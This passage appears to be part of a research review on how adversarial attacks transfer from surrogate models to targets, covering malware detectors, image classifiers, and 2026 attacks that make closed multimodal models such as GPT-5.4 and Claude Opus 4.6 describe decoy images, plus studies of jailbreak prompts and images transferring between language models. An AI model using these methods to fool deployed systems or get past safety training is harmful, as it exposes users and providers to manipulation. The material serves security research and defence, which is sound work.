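Researchers at the University of Cagliari in Italy, including several who later worked on the transfer study, had built a malware detector on this principle. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), they trained a linear SVM in the usual way but required every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound. Changing K features can then lower the score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. They called the result Sec-SVM. (Lowd and Meek's tighter prior for spam filters had already weakened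 the best good words in 2005, though it did so through an overall penalty.)

The Drebin test compared an ordinary SVM with Sec-SVM, using 30,000 training apps, 10,000 features and thresholds that gave 1% false alarms. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. The paper calls this a roughly tenfold improvement, although fifteen is only 7.5 times two. Sec-SVM's detection rate also fell more slowly when the attacker used a surrogate trained on a separate 30,000 apps. Without an attack, Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

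The attack also made different changes against each detector. It mostly added features that are rare in malware when attacking the ordinary SVM, such as a permission that appears in only 0.05% of malicious apps, but mostly removed features that are common in malware when attacking Sec-SVM. Removing features is much harder in practice, because hiding a system call can crash the app.

As an alternative that took less computation, the researchers trained 50 SVMs on random subsets of the apps and features and averaged their weights, which reduced the largest weight to about 1. The resulting detector was the most accurate on unaltered apps, with a detection rate over 96%, but gave less protection than Sec-SVM.

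Bounded weights only slow the attacker down. In 2017, Demontis and colleagues found that, after enough changes, the malware's features looked almost exactly like those of harmless apps. No classifier that uses only those features can tell the two apart at that point. The bounds also make the detector less compact, because they force it to rely on many features, some of them redundant.

### Later tests on malware

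The Cagliari group released its attack code in an open-source library, so other researchers can rerun these experiments. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) describe the library in *secml*. Later, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) attacked a neural network through two kinds of surrogate on two other malware collections. With both surrogates, larger changes generally made the attacks more successful. But some features that made malware look harmless also made it look unlike the training data, which can alert a separate monitor for unusual inputs.

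The 30-feature limit is low by current standards. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition on Drebin features in which attackers could change up to 100 features and defenders had to keep false alarms at or below 1%. The strongly regularized SVM and network had already lost almost all their protection after 30 changes.

Sec-SVM was still a standard baseline in 2026. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) argue that linear detectors and ordinary neural networks share a weakness. Both begin by summing contributions from all the features, so an attacker can cancel the evidence of malice by adding enough harmless-looking features. Bounding the weights, as Sec-SVM does, raises the number of additions needed but doesn't prevent the cancelling. Their detector, MalSets, keeps the strongest evidence on each of its internal measures instead of a sum, and its score can never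 fall when an attacker adds features. None of their five attacks evaded it, including one with perfect knowledge. An earlier detector with the same guarantee had lost about 13% of its detection rate, but Herzog and colleagues report that MalSets avoids this loss. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise features.

In the Drebin transfer tests, the attacker changed only the apps' feature lists and didn't rebuild the apps. Alatawi's tests on flow records took the same approach. Herzog and colleagues treat such results as an upper limit on what an attacker can do.

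In the Drebin tests, the surrogate also uses the same 5,000 features as the target. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) tested three malware detectors that each used a different set of features and found relatively little transfer between them, which it attributes largely to the difference in features. Someone attacking a real malware scanner may therefore gain more from finding out which features it uses than from choosing the right amount of regularization.

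## Deep image classifiers: which regularities survive

The networks in Demontis and colleagues' experiments had two hidden layers of 50 units. Current image classifiers have dozens of layers and millions of weights, so a formula that assumes a nearly linear loss may not describe them well. Researchers have since tested three rules from the small models on deep ones: attacks transfer better from smoother surrogates, aligned gradients predict transfer, and smoother targets are harder to attack.

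### Smoother surrogates

Zhang and colleagues trained one network per dataset in many ways and compared the resulting models as surrogates. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They repeated each kind of training from three random starts, crafted PGD attacks on the surrogates and tested the attacks on four other networks. They measured smoothness by averaging the loss's largest curvature at unmodified images.

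The table gives transfer rates in per cent, averaged over the four targets, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues count a transfer only if both networks were right before the attack and wrong after it.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 27 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 58 |
| Penalty on the loss's input gradient | 95 | 68 |
| Penalty on the scores' input gradients | 94 | 70 |
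| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | 97 | 52 |
| SAM plus the penalty on the scores' gradients | 98 | 77 |
| Strong label smoothing | 53 | 9 |
| Strong CutMix | 19 | 8 |

SAM searches for weights that still work well after a small change. Label smoothing trains the network to be less than fully certain of the correct label. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels.

The gradient penalties most closely resemble classical regularization, and they improved transfer greatly. But attacks from the smoothest surrogate didn't always transfer best. Both penalties gave smoother networks than SAM, yet SAM beat the penalty on the loss's gradient in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10, though it lost 11 of 12 on ImageNette. Label smoothing also made the networks smoother, but transfer fell sharply.

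Adversarial training can help or hurt, depending on how much of it the surrogate gets. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) had already explored slightly robust surrogates for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall on three commercial image-recognition services. These are the success rates, in per cent, of untargeted attacks from ImageNette surrogates at a budget of 8/255:

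| Surrogate's training | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 30.0 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial, training budget 1 | 9.6 | 38.2 | 35.0 |
| Adversarial, training budget 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 15.6 |

Mao and colleagues found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer in an earlier study of commercial services. Pooling light and heavy adversarial training could easily hide a curve of this shape.

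The benefit also depends on the size of the attack. On ImageNette, adversarial training raised the average transfer rate from 11% to 17% at a budget of 4/255, and from 59% to 97% at 16/255. This makes sense if smoothness helps by keeping the surrogate's gradient accurate farther from the original image, because a small attack stays close to that image.

*Defense That Attacks* reports a larger test from December 2025. The researchers assembled standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 network designs, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For the transfer test, they used both versions of four small designs as surrogates and both versions of eight large designs as targets, and altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

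| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Standard | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Against standard targets, the adversarially trained surrogate did better in 27 of 32 pairings, though the average gain was only about six points. The clearest exceptions were pairs of closely related designs. Attacks built on a standard DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks built on the adversarially trained version. Between two EfficientNets, the figures were 14.4% and 22.9%, and between two vision transformers, 33.9% and 39.5%. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with a standard surrogate from that family.

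These results partly match what Demontis and colleagues found for regularized surrogates. On malware, too, a weakly regularized SVM was a better surrogate than a strongly regularized one when the target was a weakly regularized SVM, but on digits the strongly regularized surrogate was better even against that target. The adversarially trained networks were trained with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's, so they probably belong on the rising part of Zhang and colleagues' curve. Their success doesn't show that more robustness would help further.

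*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds that attacks from more robust surrogates do not consistently transfer better. The study ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under direct attack and divided the ranking into tenths. Across attack methods, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred lay between −0.5 and 0.5. This is weak evidence against a curved relationship, since transfer that rises and then falls with robustness can produce a correlation near zero. The coefficients appear to compare the ten groups, in which case even 0.5 could easily be chance.

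Smoothing the surrogate therefore usually helps attacks transfer, provided the attack is large and the smoothing method doesn't turn the surrogate's gradient away from the target's.

### Aligned gradients

For each target and budget, Zhang and colleagues correlated the transfer rate with several properties of the surrogate. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for gradient alignment and from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness. The surrogate's accuracy correlated only weakly with transfer, from −0.26 to 0.29. A formula combining alignment and smoothness accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer rates, but it was fitted to those same surrogates, and predicting the transfer rates of new ones is harder.

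As with the digits, alignment mattered less for larger attacks. When the budget on CIFAR-10 rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation with alignment fell for all four targets, while the correlation with smoothness rose.

The alignment R was low, averaging 0.14 between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG-16, an older convolutional design. This is the same as between two weakly regularized linear SVMs on digits, and well above the value of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image. Attacks from the ResNet-18 fooled the VGG-16 71% of the time at 8/255.

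Alignment can also rank surrogates wrongly. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and attacked it through differently trained ResNet-18s:

| Surrogate's training | Alignment with the target | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.160 | 54 |
| Standard | 0.038 | 69 |
| SAM plus the penalty on the scores' gradients | 0.073 | 94 |

The surrogate trained the same way as the target had the best-aligned gradients, but its attack was the least successful. The size of the target's gradient can't explain this, since all three attacks had the same target. It probably happened because Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so a gradient that was well aligned at the original image soon became less useful for the attack.

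Zhang and colleagues think surrogates trained on altered data, as in Mixup, CutMix and heavy adversarial training, align poorly with ordinary targets. An attacker can at least avoid training methods that lower alignment with most other networks. Of the single methods the researchers tried, only SAM improved alignment with networks trained by every other method, so they combined it with a gradient penalty.

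*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) identifies a problem with the cosine for robust networks, which is that it includes every pixel even though their gradients are close to zero at most of them. The paper proposes marking each pixel value as positive, negative or insensitive and comparing the resulting maps. These maps were similar for pairs of robust networks but had almost no similarity for pairs of ordinary networks. Some attacks still transferred between the ordinary networks, so low similarity on this measure doesn't rule out transfer either.

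The gradient alignment rule holds up best of the three. Alignment predicts transfer well among surrogates attacking the same target, especially with small budgets, but it can fail when the surrogates differ greatly in smoothness.

### Smoother targets

Adversarial training smooths a network, and adversarially trained targets resist attacks from standard surrogates well. In *Defense That Attacks*, these attacks lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 45 points and that of adversarially trained targets by only 16. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 points. The 13.2% in the table is lower than the 26.6% mainly because the adversarially trained targets were less accurate before the attack.

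Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Attacks built on standard surrogates fooled a lightly trained VGG-16 51% of the time and a more heavily trained one 22% of the time. Against the heavily trained target, the surrogate that combined SAM and a gradient penalty raised the rate to 47%, and one with the same adversarial training as the target raised it to 70%.

Robust classifiers resist transferred attacks better when the perturbation is small. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports tests on four robust ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 4/255, using only images that every classifier in the comparison had labelled correctly. PGD attacks crafted on one robust classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded 14% to 42% of the time. Attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4%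 of the time, even though the two have the same architecture.

The paper also tests a single ResNet-50 with each of eight defences that clean an image before classification, for example by blurring, compressing or partly regenerating it. Attacks crafted on the unprotected network got past the defences 16% of the time on average, and about 7 of those 16 percentage points were errors that the cleaning caused without any attack. When the attacker crafted attacks through a ninth cleaning method, between 58% and 96% succeeded. This attacker had the classifier's exact weights, so only the cleaning step was unknown, but the result fits the pattern for adversarial training. A defence that stops attacks from undefended surrogates may do much less against attacks from a surrogate with a similar defence.

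On digits and malware, too, the best surrogates for a strongly regularized network were themselves strongly regularized. These experiments don't support Zimmer and Karame's theoretical argument that *less* smooth targets resist better. However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of smoothness, because adversarial training also changes which features a network uses. The rule holds for attacks from ordinary surrogates, but needs qualifying when the attacker chooses a robust one.

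### How test conditions change the results

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. Most of its tests use a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. Some newer methods did no better than established ones, which suggests that earlier papers had compared them unfairly.

Part of the difficulty is that the review's success rates include the target's ordinary errors, and adversarially trained networks make many of them. Those in *Defense That Attacks* mislabelled between 28% and 50% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. A basic many-step attack appears to fool an adversarially trained target more often (39.7%) than a standard VGG-16 (36.5%). A much stronger attack, GRA, raised the VGG-16's rate to 84.6% but the adversarially trained target's only to 49.7%, so most of the original 39.7%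 was probably ordinary error.

The review recommends comparing attacks mainly with others of the same type, since an attacker can combine different types. It also recommends reporting how much computation each attack uses, because many attacks gain their advantage by calculating gradients on many copies of each image. Researchers should save altered images as ordinary image files before testing, because otherwise an attack may rely on changes too fine for the file to store.

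Another recommendation is to use the latest published weights for standard networks, which were trained with stronger data augmentation. This augmentation can affect the surrogate as well as the target. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette tests, even mild CutMix lowered the average transfer rate at 8/255 from 27% to 14%. Two experiments that both use "a ResNet-50" as the surrogate may therefore produce very different results because their weights differ.

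*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that many papers can make transfer look easier than it is by allowing changes of 16/255 and accepting any wrong label. Under those conditions, plain PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks only 6.2% of the time on average. Switching to OPS, the best of the specialized attacks tested from that surrogate, raised the rate to 71.9%. Keeping plain PGD but switching the surrogate to a robust Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, raised it more, to 78% on the same three targets.

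Reducing the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 4/255 lowered the average transfer success rate of OPS from 71.9% to 14.3%. Keeping the budget at 16/255 but requiring a particular wrong label lowered it to 11.7%. With both restrictions it was 0.3%, even though 95% of the attacks still worked on the surrogate.

The paper argues that large untargeted attacks may succeed by damaging the image rather than by finding weaknesses that the classifiers share. Damage alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. In the paper's results, PGD attacks with the same budget succeeded 6% of the time from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 78% from the robust Swin-B, so the direction of the change must matter a great deal. The robust surrogate's attack may still alter the visible content more, and testing whether people can recognize the altered images would help to settle this.

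The case for reporting smaller budgets is stronger. At 4/255, PGD attacks crafted on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. They fooled the robust surrogate itself on only 32.2% of the images. Similarly, it took larger changes to make Demontis and colleagues' strongly regularized classifiers err. A robust surrogate that works very well at 16/255 may be of little use to an attacker limited to small changes.

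## Frontier models with closed weights: do the classical regularities predict transfer?

Most deep image classifiers in transfer studies have public weights, so researchers can compare the target's gradient with the surrogate's. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. An attacker can reach these models only through an interface that accepts text or images and returns text.

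The classical account predicts that attacks on a frontier model with closed weights will transfer better when the surrogate has learned similar features from similar data, when its loss is smooth, and when its input gradient points roughly the same way as the target's. But several assumptions behind that account no longer hold for such a target.

The estimate ε · S · R assumes that an attacker can move an input a small distance in any direction. That works for pixels but not for text, because an attacker can send only real words, not points between them. Even with images, the service may resize or compress the file in ways the attacker can't see. The provider may also screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, so an attack may have to get past several models at once.

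A frontier model's output is usually free text, so there is no fixed list of labels and no single decision boundary. Researchers have to decide how different an answer must be before it counts as wrong. The same input can also produce different answers.

Computing S or R requires the target's gradient. Estimating that gradient by changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a 224-by-224 colour image, and such tiny changes would rarely affect the returned text.

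### Altered photographs and closed models, 2026

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. Many contain an image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers that the language model can use. The usual surrogates are CLIP models, open encoders trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker picks two unrelated photographs and slightly alters the first until the surrogates encode it much like the second, the decoy. If the attack transfers, the closed model describes the decoy's contents when given the altered photograph.

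Three groups ran this test in 2026, each with a different attack but all with 1,000 pairs of photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao et al., 2026) appeared in May, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) in September, and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin et al., 2026) in October.

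In all three studies, the closed model described both the altered photograph and the decoy, and another language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. One study counted an attack as successful if the rating was at least 0.5, and the other two required slightly more than 0.5. The table gives the percentage of all altered photographs for which the attack succeeded.

| Closed model | May study | September study | October study |
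|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 77.2 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61.4 |
| Claude 4.6 (version not stated) | – | 81.6 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | – | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 (version not stated) | – | 80.9 | – |
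| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | – | 85.7 | – |

The newest models here are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Jia and colleagues tested in August 2026. These rates may not apply to later models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) cites.

Damage to the image can't explain these results, because an attack succeeded only if the model described one particular other photograph. Two older attacks that Jia and colleagues ran with the same budget succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, which suggests that the rating model rarely accepted unrelated descriptions. It may have accepted them more often from some of the attacked models, though. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, four weak attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against 11 other models but 9% to 16% of the time against Gemma-3-27B, which has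 open weights.

Smaller changes worked less often. Across six commercial models, Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded on average 81.4% of the time with a budget of 16/255, 67.3% with 12/255 and 47.7% with 8/255. Even the smallest of these budgets was twice the 4/255 at which attacks aiming for a particular wrong label almost never transferred between ordinary image classifiers. The attack affected answers to questions as well as descriptions, cutting six commercial models' average accuracy on questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%.

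Preprocessing gave only partial protection. Jia and colleagues tried six ways of cleaning altered photographs before sending them to six closed models. JPEG compression lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective method, which uses a neural network to restore the image, lowered it to 58.7%. (These tests used only 100 pairs. On all 1,000, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time without cleaning, so the figures from the smaller set are probably too high.)

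*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. The examples show that the attack can survive whatever processing those services apply to an image, but not how often it does.

Content filters probably did little to block the attacks in these tests, since most of the photographs showed ordinary scenes. Extra reasoning did not reliably protect the models either. Yuan and colleagues' success rates changed by less than 3 percentage points when GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash reasoned before answering. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before the reasoning starts.

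These attacks craft each image without querying the target, but Jia and colleagues chose several of their method's settings by measuring success on six closed models, which an attacker with only one attempt couldn't do. The average success rate was 66.7% against the five newer models they tested in August, compared with 75.0% against the six used in tuning. The newer models may be harder to fool, but some of the gap could come from the tuning.

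### Which classical predictions these results test

The 2026 results show that attacks transfer to closed models, but not that gradient alignment predicts which attacks will transfer, because the researchers couldn't measure the alignment. Jia and colleagues prove that one part of their method helps if the surrogate's gradients agree with the target's in a certain way, but they acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that any closed model meets this condition.

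The similarity between surrogate and target can't determine the success rate by itself. Nie and colleagues tested three attack methods with the same three CLIP surrogates against the same ten commercial models, some of which have open weights. Only the method differed, yet the average success rates were 36.2%, 44.0% and 77.1%.

The number of surrogates also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues used one CLIP encoder instead of three, their success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% against GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% against Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. The classical account can explain this. In the earlier picture of a common part of length 1 plus noise of length n, averaging the gradients of m surrogates divides their noise by √m, so the alignment with the target is

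R = 1 / √[(1 + n²/m)(1 + n²)]

With n = 2, R is 0.20 for one surrogate and 0.29 for three. This increase could be enough for many more images to meet the condition R ≥ D/ε, where D is the distance to the target's boundary. But the set of three also included a much larger encoder than the one used alone, which may account for some of the increase.

Some indirect evidence supports the prediction about smoothness. Nie and colleagues varied their surrogates at random while crafting each image, which should keep an attack from relying on one surrogate's quirks. Without this variation, their average success rate against six models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. Yuan and colleagues filtered fine pixel patterns out of the surrogates' gradients. This raised the success rate from 39.0% to 44.5% against GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% against Gemini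 3 Flash.

Both techniques smooth the attack and leave the surrogate's weights unchanged. A more direct test would compare how well attacks from a smooth surrogate and an ordinary one transfer to the same closed model, as Zhang and colleagues did with commercial image-recognition services.

Shared features are a plausible reason for the transfer, since many image encoders learn from similar pictures and captions. But knowing a model's type of encoder isn't enough to predict how vulnerable it will be. The open-weight models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-VL-8B both use encoders from the SigLIP family, yet Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 28.0% of the time against Gemma and 80.6% against Qwen. Among closed models, OpenAI's had lower success rates than Anthropic's in all three studies. Their encoders may differ, but outsiders can't check because the companies haven't published the designs.

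### Open models where images failed to transfer, 2024

Two years earlier, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found almost no transfer among more than 40 open models. They optimized images to make a model comply with harmful requests. An image optimized on one model always worked on that model but failed on the others, even those with the same encoder or language model. An image optimized on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

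The images transferred only between near-copies. In one test, four models started from the same weights and were trained on overlapping data. An image optimized on one of them raised its harmfulness score to about 87.5%, and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training weakened the effect, even on the same data. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked a model after one pass through its training data, the image had little effect on the version that had completed three passes.

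Using more surrogates helped if they were all near-copies of the target. With eight such surrogates, the target's score came close to the maximum. But the images never worked on one target, which had been trained in two stages instead of one.

The classical account does not easily explain these failures, because models with the same encoder should share many features. The failures are consistent with a common part plus noise if the common part is close to zero for this kind of attack. Averaging then removes the noise but leaves almost nothing that points towards the target's weakness.

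Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that such transfer is impossible, and their task was harder than the one in the 2026 studies. They needed a single image that worked with many requests and made the model write answers it would normally refuse. The 2026 attacks used a new image each time and changed what the model appeared to see.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

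A year later, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, by some of the same researchers, proposed an explanation that builds on the distinction between attacks on a model's input and attacks on its internal representation.

The proof uses two networks with identical outputs. The first computes a representation φ(x) and takes the weighted sum w · φ(x). The second rotates the representation and applies the matching rotation to the weights, so the two rotations cancel. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

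Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If δ is the best attack on the first network, the second suffers a fraction of the harm equal to

cos θ = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw, and its cosine is the gradient alignment R, measured on the internal representation instead of the input. For a random rotation in H dimensions, this cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H. With 4,096 dimensions, the change typically moves the second network's output less than 2% as far as the first's, and half the time in the opposite direction.

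An image is an input, so this doesn't immediately explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer. A small network called the adapter translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The proposed explanation is that each adapter learns its own translation, so an image acts on the language model much like a change to its internal representation. In the 2025 tests, no two models represented the same pictures similarly just after the adapter. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and adapter and optimized that representation directly, their attacks did transfer.

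Text reaches these models without an adapter, and text attacks transferred to some of them up to 100% of the time and to others not at all. The attacks worked more often when the surrogate and target had the same language model. An earlier text attack, built on the open model Vicuna, raised harmfulness scores by about 24% on the closed models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, all released in 2022 or 2023.

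The adapter may also explain why the 2026 attacks succeeded. If an altered picture of a panda makes the encoder produce roughly what it would for a real dog, any adapter that handles pictures of dogs correctly will pass on "dog". An attack that relies on the quirks of one adapter has no such reason to transfer to a model with a different one. This explanation would reconcile the two sets of results, but it is a conjecture, because they involve different models, attacks and measures of success. The 2025 tests also cover only models with adapters, and a closed model may process images and text together from the start.

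### Predicting transfer from similar representations

If gradients are unavailable, perhaps the similarity of two models' representations can predict transfer instead. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. It equals 1 if the arrangements match, even if one is a rotated version of the other.

That makes CKA unreliable for predicting whether attacks on internal representations transfer. In the proof above, the two representations differ only by a rotation, so their CKA is exactly 1, yet the attack usually fails. In the language model experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, CKA was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models, although attacks on representations rarely transferred between such models. The average cosine between their representations, which does change under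 rotation, was below 0.05. For 13 versions of one Llama model, the cosine was above 0.9 and attacks transferred well.

CKA is a more sensible measure for attacks on the input, because each model converts the altered input into its own representation. Nie and colleagues used it to compare CLIP encoders with two open multimodal models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They found that the surrogate and target weren't always most similar at their final layers, so they designed an attack that uses several late layers, and it worked better than earlier attacks. Similarity is therefore a useful guide to designing an attack, but this result doesn't show whether similarity can predict which targets are vulnerable.

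*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares similarity with transfer in open question-answering systems. The systems shared a language model and an adapter but had different encoders, one ordinary CLIP and three adversarially trained. With a budget of 4/255, attacks crafted on ordinary CLIP fooled it 35.0% of the time and the robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks between robust encoders succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with about 13% for direct attacks.

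The paper's sensitivity maps followed the same pattern, as they had for image classifiers. But the experiment covered only four encoders in two distinct groups, so it provides little evidence about less obvious cases.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a much larger test in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open language models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,329 prompts designed to get past safety training, ten times each, and another language model scored the answers.

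To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation. They divided the number of neighbour links that two models share by the number that appear in either model. If the models share 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, there are 140 different links per prompt, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

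They then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. The prediction was never poor for highly similar pairs of models, but for dissimilar pairs it was sometimes good and sometimes poor. High similarity therefore suggested that two models shared weaknesses, though dissimilar models could share them too. The measure depends only on how the prompts rank by strength on the first model, so it can be high even if few of them succeed on the second.

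The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. Similarity in this group may partly reflect which models come from the same family.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether making two models more similar makes attacks transfer better between them. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, much as Papernot and colleagues had trained surrogates on answers from Amazon's and Google's classifiers. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and attacks transferred better in all three pairs.

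This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of similar representations, because imitation also makes the two models' answers more alike. The similarity between representations also jumped early in training and then levelled off, and transfer didn't improve in the same pattern.

All 20 models had open weights, and the measure requires access to both models' internal representations. Outsiders can't compute it for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI and Anthropic could compare their own models with the open ones an attacker is likely to use as surrogates.
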